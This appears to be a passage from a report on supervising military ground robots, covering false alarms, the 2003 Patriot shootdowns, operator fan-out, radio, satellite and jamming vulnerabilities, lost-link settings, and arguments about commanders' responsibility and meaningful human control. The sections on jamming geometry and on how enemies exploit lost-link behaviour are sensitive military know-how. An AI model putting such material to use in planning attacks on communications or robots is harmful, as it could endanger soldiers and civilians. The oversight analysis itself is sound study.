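Self-diagnosis of this kind finds broken parts more easily than mistaken judgements. At the washed-out track, the camera works but the software is wrong about what the picture shows. In his introduction to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Schraagen notes that small changes to an image can fool the neural networks that classify it. The software may give the wrong label with high confidence, so a warning that depends on low confidence would not trigger. A second source of information, such as a recent aerial photograph of the track, gives the robot a better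 chance of detecting the mistake.

Explanations can help people judge whether a robot is acting on wrong information about its surroundings. Schraagen points out that neural networks calculate with tens of millions of parameters, which humans cannot follow, and that the networks are poor at producing explanations of their own results. An engineer investigating an accident may need a thorough reconstruction, but an operator with seven seconds could not read one. A short message such as "dark area ahead, treated as shadow" would show the operator where to look and what to doubt.

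### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm shortens the time an operator needs to notice a failure. But when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones, just as wrongful actions outnumbered correct ones at the closed zone. Suppose a robot checks itself once on each of 1,000 stretches of track and something is wrong on 2 percent of them. If the alarm detects 90 percent of the failures and also sounds on 5 percent of the stretches where nothing is wrong, the operator gets 18 real alarms and 49 false ones.

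The alarm sounds for 18 of the 20 failures and for 49 of the 980 stretches without a failure. The operator therefore hears 67 alarms, of which 18, or about 27 percent, are real.

| Alarm setting | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| 99% detection, 5% false alarms | 20 | 49 | 0 | 29% |
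| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 18 | 10 | 2 | 65% |
| 70% detection, 1% false alarms | 14 | 10 | 6 | 59% |

Detecting nearly every failure hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms raises that share a great deal, but designers often do this by making the alarm less sensitive, so it misses more failures, as in the last row.

An operator who has responded to 49 false alarms will probably respond more slowly to the next one, or ignore it. One way to limit this is to use two alert levels. On weak evidence of a failure, the robot slows down by itself and shows a quiet notice, and only strong evidence triggers a sound. If the robot is in fact failing, its lower speed has already given the operator more time to respond.

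### Losing track while the automation works

Many operators are badly prepared to respond even to a good alarm, because they have stopped following what the robot is doing. Psychologists call this state of mind being "out of the loop". An operator with a working stop button is "on the loop" in the military sense, but can still be out of the loop in the psychological sense.

In a 1995 study, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. They varied how much of the task the program did. Then the program failed. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, took longer to decide without it. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively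 working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

Endsley continued this work with David Kaber. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people ran a simulated control task at several levels of automation. They did best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, people recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

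This suggests that a robot should do part of the job and leave the operator enough to do to keep track of what is happening. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of intermediate levels of automation as having mixed results. An operator who has to confirm the robot's position at each checkpoint, for example, might soon do so without looking.

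These were laboratory tasks, and none of the participants had spent a night watching a radar screen. In 2004, an American general whose air-defence crews had done so asked how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot air-defence system since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

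The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The battery's equipment sent the aircraft an identification signal and received no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both airmen.

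The crew had a minute, six times as long as the takeover at the washed-out track, but little information that could have made them doubt the software. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

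The Tornado's crew also had a takeover problem. The inquiry found a fault in the aircraft's identification equipment, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. A procedure existed for flying with broken identification equipment, but the crew could not use it because they did not know about the fault.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot's "largely automatic" procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor fit for this war. Patriot units faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace. With so few missiles among so many flights, false alarms are a serious problem. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about 4 of every 13 apparent missiles on the screens would have been friendly aircraft.

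After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to make room for human judgement. Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the units ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the false track's location, and the Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

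The officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An extra human step had given commanders a second chance to check, but it also meant that a routine instruction had the same effect as an order to fire.

Hawley blames the Army for trusting the system naïvely, preparing its crews poorly and failing to see how different supervision is from manual control. He had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both reported that crews had learned to trust the system. The inquiry also listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, including the aircraft's route and the broad criteria for recognising a missile. Overtrust probably made the accident more likely, but better-trained crews would still have seen the aircraft wrongly labelled on their screens.

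The crew also had some reason to trust the system. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and eight of the engagements were judged successes and one a probable success. Hawley accepts that during a mass missile attack, operators who distrust the automation and interfere too much could be overwhelmed. Crews need a sense of when the system is likely to be wrong, and this crew had little training or outside information from which to form one.

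### A collision in a navy trial

Noticing a failure can distract people from the next danger. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when one stalled. Reuters reported that while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat struck the first and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed and apparently continuing on its course afterwards.

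People had noticed the stalled boat and were working out what was wrong with it. They should probably have halted or diverted everything nearby first, since the boat was in the path of others. It is unclear whether anyone was watching the second boat or could have stopped it in time. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the problems in these trials to software, failed communications and human error, which fits a takeover that went wrong at several steps.

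### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise "fan-out". At the 2004 workshop, the computer scientist Michael Goodrich described the two measurements behind it. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. The usual formula is:

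fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

The operator attends to one robot and, in the meantime, the others run by themselves.

In US Army trials reported at the same workshop, experimental ground vehicles drove themselves about 88 percent of the time, and each human intervention lasted one to three minutes. If the interventions averaged two minutes and filled the other 12 percent, each vehicle ran alone for about 14 minutes 40 seconds between interventions. Fan-out would then be 1 + 14.7 ÷ 2, or about 8.3, so one person could supervise eight vehicles.

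This leaves out the time an operator needs to regain awareness. An operator who turns to a robot after a quarter of an hour has to find out where it is, what it was doing and why it stopped. If that takes another minute, each intervention lasts three minutes and fan-out falls to 1 + 14.7 ÷ 3, or about 5.9, so the operator can supervise five vehicles. Goodrich's definition of interaction time should already include this minute, but anyone who times only the steering will miss it.

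Five robots are still too many for one operator if a robot in trouble cannot wait. A robot that has halted under trees can wait three minutes, but one driving towards a hole cannot. Each robot needs the operator about 17 percent of the time. If the robots need help independently of one another, then whenever one needs it, there is about a 53 percent chance that at least one of the other four does too. That chance is higher if one cause, such as jamming or heavy rain, affects all the robots at once. Fan-out estimates how many robots a person can keep working, and it overstates how many that person can save from accidents.

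In practice, robots at the time needed far more people than one for every five. The National Research Council reports that soldiers testing robot controllers in Afghanistan needed at least two people per robot, one to steer and the other to watch their surroundings. A team that sent robots into abandoned mines used nine people per robot. Twenty years later, the Kharkiv supply robot drove 93 percent of its route by distance on its own. To work out how many such robots one dispatcher can supervise, a planner needs the share of time instead, which is likely to be lower because operators take over on the hardest stretches.

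### Why people decline to take over

An operator may notice and understand a failure but still not take over, partly because of past false alarms. If only 27 percent of alarms are real, waiting a few seconds will usually prove right.

Waiting is still a bad policy for the army wherever halting is safe. An operator who halts the robot every time that alarm goes off will halt it needlessly about 2.7 times for every real failure. Always halting is therefore worthwhile if an ignored failure does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a needless halt. Losing a robot and its ammunition does far more harm than a few short delays.

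Fear of blame can discourage an operator from halting a robot. Everyone will know who is responsible if a halt delays ammunition and the robot turns out to be working properly, but people may blame the software if the operator does nothing and the robot crashes. An operator who expects as much trouble for a needless halt as for a lost robot has a personal reason to wait. Ukraine's equipment points, which reward only successful missions, could add to this pressure.

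Research on blame suggests that people judge machines mainly by the harm they cause and humans by their intentions. Taking over therefore changes how others will judge the result, because it then comes from a human decision rather than a software failure. This finding cannot be used to predict whether a particular operator will step in.

Fear of blame can also have the opposite effect. After the F-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had not ended the engagement once the missile was in the air. Hawley considered this unjust and thought the crew probably did not know they had fired at an aircraft. Other officers might conclude from such a case that they should intervene more often or avoid the job.

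A commander can make it easier to decide whether to halt a robot by stating before the mission that nobody will be punished for a halt made in good faith. Investigators should then judge the operator by what was on the screen at the time.

Designers can also take away the operator's choice about when to take over. Some aircraft autopilots switch themselves off when their instruments disagree, which forces the pilot to fly. This prevents people from putting off the decision, but it can give them control at a bad moment. A ground robot should usually slow down or stop to get the operator's attention before handing over control.

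Some superiors, by contrast, take over too readily. A commander at headquarters who thinks a robot is heading into danger may seize the controls without knowing that the operator chose that route to avoid a mine. People tend to overestimate how much control they have, and a video feed with a joystick beside it probably encourages this. A unit can reduce the risk by requiring the commander to speak to the operator before steering, except in emergencies defined in the plan.

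### Training for failure

De Boisboissel wants leaders and operators to train with their equipment, but also without it or with it partly broken. Training with a failing robot teaches operators to recognise trouble and take over. Training without the robot maintains the skills they will need if it fails completely, such as steering by hand or carrying ammunition on foot. Doing both takes time and spare robots, which a unit at the front may not have.

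The driving studies offer some evidence that practice helps. Drivers took over one second faster on average the second time than the first. A vehicle moving at 15 kilometres an hour travels about 4 metres in that time. But the drivers had usually practised in the same session or the one before, so the result is weak evidence about an operator who last practised six months ago.

Hawley criticises Patriot training before 2003 for drilling crews in fixed procedures, which prepared them badly for anything unusual. He recommends training with difficult cases that force people to think. For a supply robot, an instructor might mix false alarms with real failures, including some that set off no alarm, and leave trainees to tell them apart.

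After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer, and that soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Mistakes of the same kind still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He also doubts that simulators can prepare people for every extreme situation, since designers find these the hardest to foresee. Training is therefore worthwhile, but a commander should not rely on it to shorten a takeover from ten seconds to seven.

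### Better displays and fewer robots

Displays can save time at several steps. In the driving studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to alarms they could hear or feel than to alarms they could only see. This comparison rests on only a handful of experiments, but the difference is large. A vibrating armband is inexpensive and would also suit an operator who cannot use sound near the enemy.

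To help operators understand a situation faster, Wickens recommended keeping an overall picture of it visible even while they look at details, and adding alerts for neglected tasks. A robot's display could also replay the ten seconds before an alarm and show what the robot will do next if nobody intervenes. For the officer in the F-18 incident, the most useful display might have been a warning beside the launcher control that making a launcher ready would cause it to fire.

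Robots at disaster sites provide some evidence that situation awareness helps operators. The roboticist Robin Murphy told the 2004 workshop that operators with high situation awareness were nine times as likely to find a victim. The figure may exaggerate the effect, because experts rated the operators' awareness while watching them work, and an operator's success could have influenced the rating. Murphy's teams assign two people to each robot, so one can think about the surroundings while the other steers.

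After the Patriot incidents, Army Research Laboratory researchers recommended that the Army redesign the automation around effective operator control and reconsider how much expertise a crew needs, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Defense Science Board likewise called for more operator involvement and for new software, displays and training to support it.

Giving each operator fewer robots is the most dependable way to shorten the wait for attention. Based on the figures from the Army trials, the chance that another robot needs help at the same moment falls from about 53 percent with five robots to 17 percent with two. This requires more operators, and armies are short of them. A commander can assign them where there is the least time to react, with one person supervising five robots on a familiar supply road and another supervising a single robot near the enemy.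 At the washed-out track, if the failure begins 30 metres from the gap, even an operator with one robot is too slow. There the robot has to drive more slowly, or stop by itself whenever it cannot tell a shadow from a hole.

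## When the connection to the robot is lost

The ten-second takeover at the washed-out track allowed one second for the halt command to reach the robot and the brakes to take hold. If a hill or a jammer blocks the signal, the command never arrives, however quickly the operator spotted the hole.

To take back control, an operator needs a link that can send commands to the robot and return live video. A halt command takes a few bytes, while live video takes millions of bits every second, so a weak link may still carry the command after the video has frozen. The operator can then stop the robot but cannot see whether it is in a good place to stop.

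### Radio, relays, satellites and cable

Radio links to ground robots mostly need a clear line between the two antennas. Over perfectly flat ground, the curve of the Earth limits that line to about

distance in kilometres = 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. A robot with its antenna 1 metre up and an operator with a 4-metre mast can therefore connect over at most 3.57 × (1 + 2), or about 10.7 kilometres. Real ground is worse. The 7th Rapid Response Corps, a Ukrainian formation, gives the range of the Kurier, a Russian robot with a grenade launcher, as 3 to 10 kilometres.

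Jorge Rivero operated bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan as a US Marine. He writes for the Modern War Institute that his team's missions failed most often because they lost the line of sight around buildings and ditches. When that happened, the team leader had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

A relay drone avoids this problem by flying high. At an altitude of 100 metres, it can in principle reach the same robot from about 39 kilometres away.

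Hills rarely block satellite links. Starlink's satellites orbit only a few hundred kilometres up, so the delay is usually below a tenth of a second, in which a robot travelling at 15 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre. Capacity is a bigger problem than delay. Rivero reports that Starlink terminals in Ukraine often provide as little as 10 megabits per second. If a robot has four cameras that each need 4 megabits per second, that is enough for only two at full quality, so the operator has to accept a poorer picture to watch all four.

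A fibre-optic cable, which the robot unwinds behind it, carries plenty of video and is immune to radio jamming. But it can snag on a stump, and a robot returning along the same track may drive over it.

| Link | Range | Delay | Capacity | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | A few kilometres, up to 10 for the Kurier | Very short | Enough for video while the signal is strong | Hills, buildings, jamming, friendly transmitters |
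| Relay drone | Tens of kilometres in principle | Slightly longer than direct radio | About the same as radio | An empty battery, bad weather, enemy fire, jamming |
| Satellite | Anywhere with open sky and service | Usually under 0.1 seconds | Sometimes too little for video | Dense trees, powerful jammers, the provider |
| Fibre-optic cable | The length of the cable | Very short | Ample | Snags, vehicle tracks, explosions |

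A single direct radio link rarely covers the whole of today's 15 to 20 kilometre routes. A battalion commander also told Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire* that one evacuation by robot can take 15 to 20 hours. A link with a 95 percent chance of holding through any given hour has only about a 36 percent chance of holding for 20 hours without a break.

### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a receiver is using. Its effect depends on how strong the noise is at the receiver compared with the wanted signal. Over open ground, both weaken with the square of the distance.

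Suppose an operator and an enemy jammer are 10 kilometres apart, and a robot has driven 8 kilometres from the operator straight towards the jammer. All three transmit with equal power. The robot is four times as far from the operator as from the jammer, so it receives the jammer's noise 16 times as strongly as the operator's commands. The operator is 8 kilometres from the robot and 10 from the jammer, and so receives the robot's video about 1.6 times as strongly as the noise. An operator may therefore still get a picture from a robot that no longer receives commands.

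Soldiers long considered Starlink largely immune to jamming. In July, Hunder (2026) reported in *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* that a Russian system called Volna Kupol Garant could destabilise the connection over about 20 square kilometres. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said Ukraine had detected about ten of these systems. Bidochko notes that the jammers target drones far behind the front but affect any ground robot using the same connection.

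A circle of 20 square kilometres is about 5 kilometres across. A robot crossing through the middle would be out of contact for 20 minutes at 15 kilometres an hour, but for two and a half hours at 2 kilometres an hour, which is what robots average on bad ground.

Ukraine has responded by attacking the jammers. A drone crew commander told Hunder that his Starlink drones flew without problems as soon as his unit had hit one, which consisted of six large boxes resembling trailers. Mukhina (2026) reported in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* that by November Russia was fielding more jammers and camouflaging them, and Beskrestnov now put the coverage of each at 25 square kilometres. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast* that Ukraine was still hunting them that month.

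### A link that somebody else owns

On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connections above certain speeds. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives thresholds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit and the machine. Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026) reports that one open-source project recorded 71 percent fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than on average in the previous month.

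Ground robots are far too slow to reach even the lowest of those speeds, but the episode still matters for them because someone outside the Ukrainian army changed the link overnight and without warning. Who did so is disputed. In The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the satellites, says the US military and president decide on any limits, while US officials deny ordering them. Militarnyi attributes the order to the White House.

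Accounts differ on when the limits applied. Kuragina writes that they ended on 24 October and that President Zelensky announced their return on 12 November. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that a cap of 160 kilometres an hour was still in place (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026). Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that there were any restrictions. A planner can look for a jammer on a map, but has no comparable way to find out what a foreign provider will do.

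### The Bizon evacuation

The evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 shows how little a crew may know once communication stops. A soldier of Ukraine's 25th Separate Airborne Brigade had lost a foot to a mine. His brigade judged the route too heavily mined and too exposed for a conventional vehicle, so it sent a Bizon ground robot with a capsule to carry him.

*Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated* (Levytska, 2026) describes a robot that had picked up a wounded soldier and covered about half the route when its crew was told to hide it because there were many drones overhead. Nets along the roadside made it hard to turn into the forest, so the crew stopped the robot on the road, where a Russian drone hit it.

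There was no communication for 10 to 15 minutes. The brigade commander reported that a drone had probably struck the robot, that the brigade might have lost it, and that someone needed to fly over and look. The soldier telephoned about five minutes later. He had no new injuries, and soldiers from a neighbouring brigade took him the rest of the way.

ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026) differs on some points. In that account, the drone hit the robot while it was moving, and the crew lost voice contact with the man in the capsule. He then jumped out and reached the neighbouring brigade's position. Neither account mentions whether the operator could still steer the robot. The brief loss of contact that Bidochko mentions may have been only an intercom failure.

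The silence could have meant a broken intercom, a destroyed robot or a dead passenger, and no setting in the robot would have let the crew find out which. If the Bizon had been able to drive on by itself, it might have arrived at the handover point with an empty capsule. A surveillance drone already overhead would have helped more.

Stopping on an open road probably made the robot easier to hit, but one case is weak evidence. In February, a drone directly hit another robot evacuating wounded soldiers near Pokrovsk, but the robot kept going and brought back both passengers (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit*, 2026).

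### Six lost-link behaviours

Lost-link behaviour is what a robot is set to do when it loses its connection to the operator. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, Beskrestnov says that a ground robot that loses its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state. Bidochko lists the ability to continue or return after losing communications among the developers' current priorities, which suggests that many robots still cannot do either.

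Before any of these behaviours can start, the robot must detect that the link has failed. It usually does this by measuring the time since the operator's last regular signal. During the October restrictions, some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time. A robot with a 5-second limit would treat every such gap as a lost link. With a 60-second limit, a robot driving autonomously at 15 kilometres an hour would travel 250 metres before it reacted. A robot under remote control cannot wait that long, because nobody is steering it while the link is down. The limit for a gun should be much shorter than the limit for the wheels.

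The table applies each behaviour to a robot bringing a wounded soldier home and to a robot with a machine gun guarding the edge of an inhabited village.

| Behaviour | Robot carrying a wounded soldier | Armed robot near civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stop where it is | Dangerous on open ground | Acceptable only if the gun locks too |
| Wait for a set time | Useful under cover during a short gap | Useful with the gun locked |
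| Return | Good if it leads towards the medics | Removes the gun, but the robot may meet people on the way |
| Continue the mission | Often best on a known route | Unacceptable if it includes firing |
| Switch to another channel | Worth trying first | Worth trying first, but the new picture may be too poor to show civilians |
| Disable itself | Strands the patient | Sensible for the gun, but an explosion could kill the people nearby |

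The reason the link failed matters a great deal to the wounded soldier. Suppose the robot drives at 5 kilometres an hour and loses contact 1 kilometre into a jammed area 5 kilometres wide. It can reach the far side in 48 minutes or return to the near side in 12. If it stops, contact may not return until someone destroys the jammer, which took several hours from detection in one of the strikes Hunder describes. If a ridge is blocking the signal, moving 100 metres in either direction may be enough to restore contact. A good receiver can often distinguish the two cases, since a jammer raises the noise and a ridge only weakens the signal.

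The evacuation robot can therefore reasonably continue by default, provided it can find its way without satellite navigation, which the enemy may also be jamming. The patient needs some control too. A handle that opens the capsule from inside and a button that halts the robot would work without a radio link.

An armed robot should lock its gun first, then try another channel and stand still for a few minutes. If contact does not return, it could withdraw along a lane that the planners have checked for people. But a robot that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians should stay where it is until soldiers come to collect it, even though someone may capture it or a child may climb on it before they arrive.

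### Choosing the setting beforehand

The commander has to choose the robot's lost-link behaviour as part of the employment framework, because nobody can correct a bad choice after the link has failed. A manufacturer's default is a poor substitute because the manufacturer does not know whether the robot will be carrying water, a patient or explosives.

The right response to a lost connection can change during a mission. Suppose a robot is set to return to the last place where it had a good signal. On the way out, this takes it away from the enemy. On the way home with a wounded soldier, that place may be behind it, so the same setting would carry the soldier towards the front. The crew can change the setting once the soldier is on board, while the link still works, and the plan should make this a step in the loading procedure.

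The enemy will also learn the settings by watching. If robots always stop when they lose contact, the enemy can use a jammer on a bare stretch of road to turn them into stationary targets. If they always return to their starting point, a drone can follow one back to its crew. A unit can vary the meeting points and waiting times, but it should not vary the rule that the gun locks when contact is lost, because civilians' safety depends on it.

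### The dilemma of jamming

Jamming makes a robot's autonomy more useful, but it also makes it harder for an operator to intervene. An operator with a perfect link can steer the robot by hand, so autonomous mode mainly saves work. If jamming cuts the link completely, only a robot that can act by itself can finish the mission, and nobody can stop it if it goes wrong.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an autonomous robot makes a serious mistake on 20 of 1,000 missions, and an operator in contact with it would correct 90 percent of those mistakes. If the link works 95 percent of the time, about 3 mistakes go uncorrected. If jamming reduces that to 40 percent, the number rises to about 13. It would probably be higher in practice, because a jammer that also blocks satellite navigation makes mistakes more common.

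De Boisboissel wants leaders to be able to regain command "at any time". Taken literally, this would confine autonomous mode to places where the army could steer the robot remotely anyway, which would remove one of the strongest reasons for having that mode. An army that wants robots to work under jamming has to accept periods when nobody can reach them, but it can still limit what the robots may do then.

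### Driving without a link, but not firing

The most widely applicable limit is to let a robot that loses contact move by itself but not use force. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be unable to select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not repeat this rule in its paragraph on semi-autonomous weapons.

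This limit lets the enemy disarm a robot with a jammer. If soldiers are relying on its gun for cover, they lose that cover just when the enemy is ready to attack. Separating movement from the use of force also does not work for robots that carry explosives to a target, since driving there is most of the attack. A rule against selecting new targets would not have protected the Russians who surrendered in July 2025, because the operator had already chosen their dugout. The robot would also need an instruction not to explode without a new command.

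### Permissions that expire

A commander can give permission to use force for a few minutes at a time, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. The current US directive partly does this by setting a time limit on engagements.

If each permission lasts 10 minutes and the operator renews it whenever it runs out, a robot that loses its link at a random moment keeps its permission for another 5 minutes on average and 10 at most. That is long enough for a family to walk into the street. A one-minute permission reduces the risk, but even a short gap in the signal disarms the robot, and the operator has to confirm the same thing so often that it soon becomes a habit. The robot also needs its own reliable clock, because if it takes the time from satellite navigation, a false signal could keep an old permission valid.

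### Several links at once

Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic alternative to Starshield is a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones, since an independent satellite network would take years to build. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute, which Bidochko cites, wants robots to switch between channels automatically.

Two links seldom fail independently. If they did, two links that each fail 10 percent of the time would both be down only 1 percent of the time. But if a single cause, such as a deep ravine or a drone strike on the robot, cuts both links 5 percent of the time, both are down slightly over 5 percent of the time. Each extra radio also adds weight, uses battery and gives the enemy another signal to detect. The best pairs, such as a fibre-optic cable and a satellite terminal, fail for different reasons.

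Software can also work with less data. Romaniak and Levus, of Lviv Polytechnic, have designed and tested control software for supply robots whose links suffer from long delays and lost data. One of its methods extracts the regions of interest from the image. If the software sent those in detail and the rest coarsely or not at all, a weak link could still carry a view of the road ahead. The danger is that the software, which chooses the regions, may leave out the part of the image where a person is stepping out from behind a wall.

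The armed robot near the village could be controlled only by cable, with its gun set to lock as soon as the cable breaks. The robot could then go only as far as the cable reaches, which may be enough for guarding a fixed place. If the task is further away and no other connection is likely to hold, the commander can send the robot without ammunition and use only its camera, or leave the task to soldiers.

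## Whether responsibility requires the power to intervene

A commander who sends an armed robot into a jammed area accepts that nobody may be able to stop it for an hour or more. If it kills a farmer in that hour, someone has to answer for the death. De Boisboissel wants leaders to be able to regain command "at any time", partly because he thinks only humans can bear responsibility. Set out in steps, the argument is:

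1. A commander must answer for what the robot does.
2. People can answer only for what they can steer.
3. Therefore the commander must be able to take back control at any time.

If the argument is sound, the commander should not have sent the robot, even if it comes back without harming anyone.

### Why the commander answers for the robot

Few people dispute that humans must answer for what robots do. In 2019 the UN expert group agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, bases its proposed rules for autonomous weapons on this principle.

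A commander may have to answer for a death without being to blame for it. The commander must explain why they sent the robot and what they did to prevent harm, but some of the blame may belong to others, such as a manufacturer that hid a fault. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If so, the practical difficulty is that designers, commanders and operators can all blame one another. Making the commander answer first at least gives investigators a starting point.

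### The case for control at any time

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gives an influential argument that people are responsible only for what they can control. On this view, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. The technician can hardly see, and signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias would hold nobody responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents him as arguing that the less people can control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

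De Boisboissel reasons that leaders need a feel for the battlefield because they give military action its meaning and adapt their plans as events unfold. This suggests that a commander's responsibility includes a duty to respond to new facts as well as to explain afterwards what happened. Suppose a robot is due to destroy a house at 10:20, and at 10:05 the commander learns that a family has moved in. The commander has a duty to stop the attack, but cannot do so without a way to reach the robot, however carefully the staff planned the mission.

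Ray Ramos bases his defence of human judgement on a mistake he made. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

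Ramos accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the evidence, but he still opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to judge which. He argues that software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is much less to confuse them.

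His experience supports human judgement before each attack more than the power to take back control. He could not stop the bullets once his men had fired, but he still took responsibility because he had assessed the situation and given the order.

### Responsibility for what is out of reach

Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, notes in *Conscientious Centaurs* that a Marine who fires a rifle remains responsible for the shot. Yet once the firing pin strikes, the Marine cannot control whether the wind moves the bullet or someone steps in front of it. Similarly, a company commander remains responsible after deployment, despite being unable to control everything that individual Marines do.

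One weakness of the comparison with deployed Marines is that a court can try a Marine who commits a crime, but not a robot. The commander is therefore not the only person who can answer for a Marine's crime, while responsibility for a robot's actions falls entirely on the people who built and sent it. Commanders' legal responsibility for their troops also depends on what they knew and what preventive measures they could have taken. The law therefore includes a limited version of the claim that people are responsible only for what they can control.

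Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer properly when they hit someone, but they are responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, the technician in the Mars example could not have saved the vehicle in the sandstorm, but whoever decided to drive in a sandstorm with a 20-minute delay could have waited.

This reasoning only works if the danger was foreseeable. Alexander discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who has run into the road. The driver will feel terrible regret, and we would find it strange if he did not. Alexander argues that people who deploy autonomous weapons may likewise suffer for what the weapons do, even when the outcome was beyond their control. But feeling responsible does not make someone guilty. A commander whose well-tested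 robot fails in a way nobody could have predicted resembles the truck driver, while one who sent a robot into farmland at harvest time, knowing that it confuses tractors with tanks, is closer to the drunk driver.

A more defensible premise would be that people are responsible only for what they could have foreseen and, at some point, prevented. This premise does not imply that a commander who cannot intervene during a mission has no responsibility for it, because the commander could have prevented harm by setting narrower limits or by not sending the robot.

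The duty to respond to new facts still applies. If the commander learns about the family at 10:05 and cannot reach the robot, the earlier decision to send a robot that nobody could stop needs justifying. That decision might be justified if the house was a missile site deep in a closed military zone, but probably not if it was in a town that people were returning to.

### Meaningful human control

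Much of this debate has used the term "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined it in 2013, when he called for such control over individual attacks by autonomous weapons. The term became widely used before anyone had defined it in detail.

Writers still disagree about what people must control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) contrasts Heather Roff and Moyes, who require deliberate human judgement over each engagement, with Merel Ekelhof, who finds that control is spread across the whole process of selecting and attacking targets. By Ekelhof's account, an analyst who removes a school from a target list exercises control days before anyone launches a weapon.

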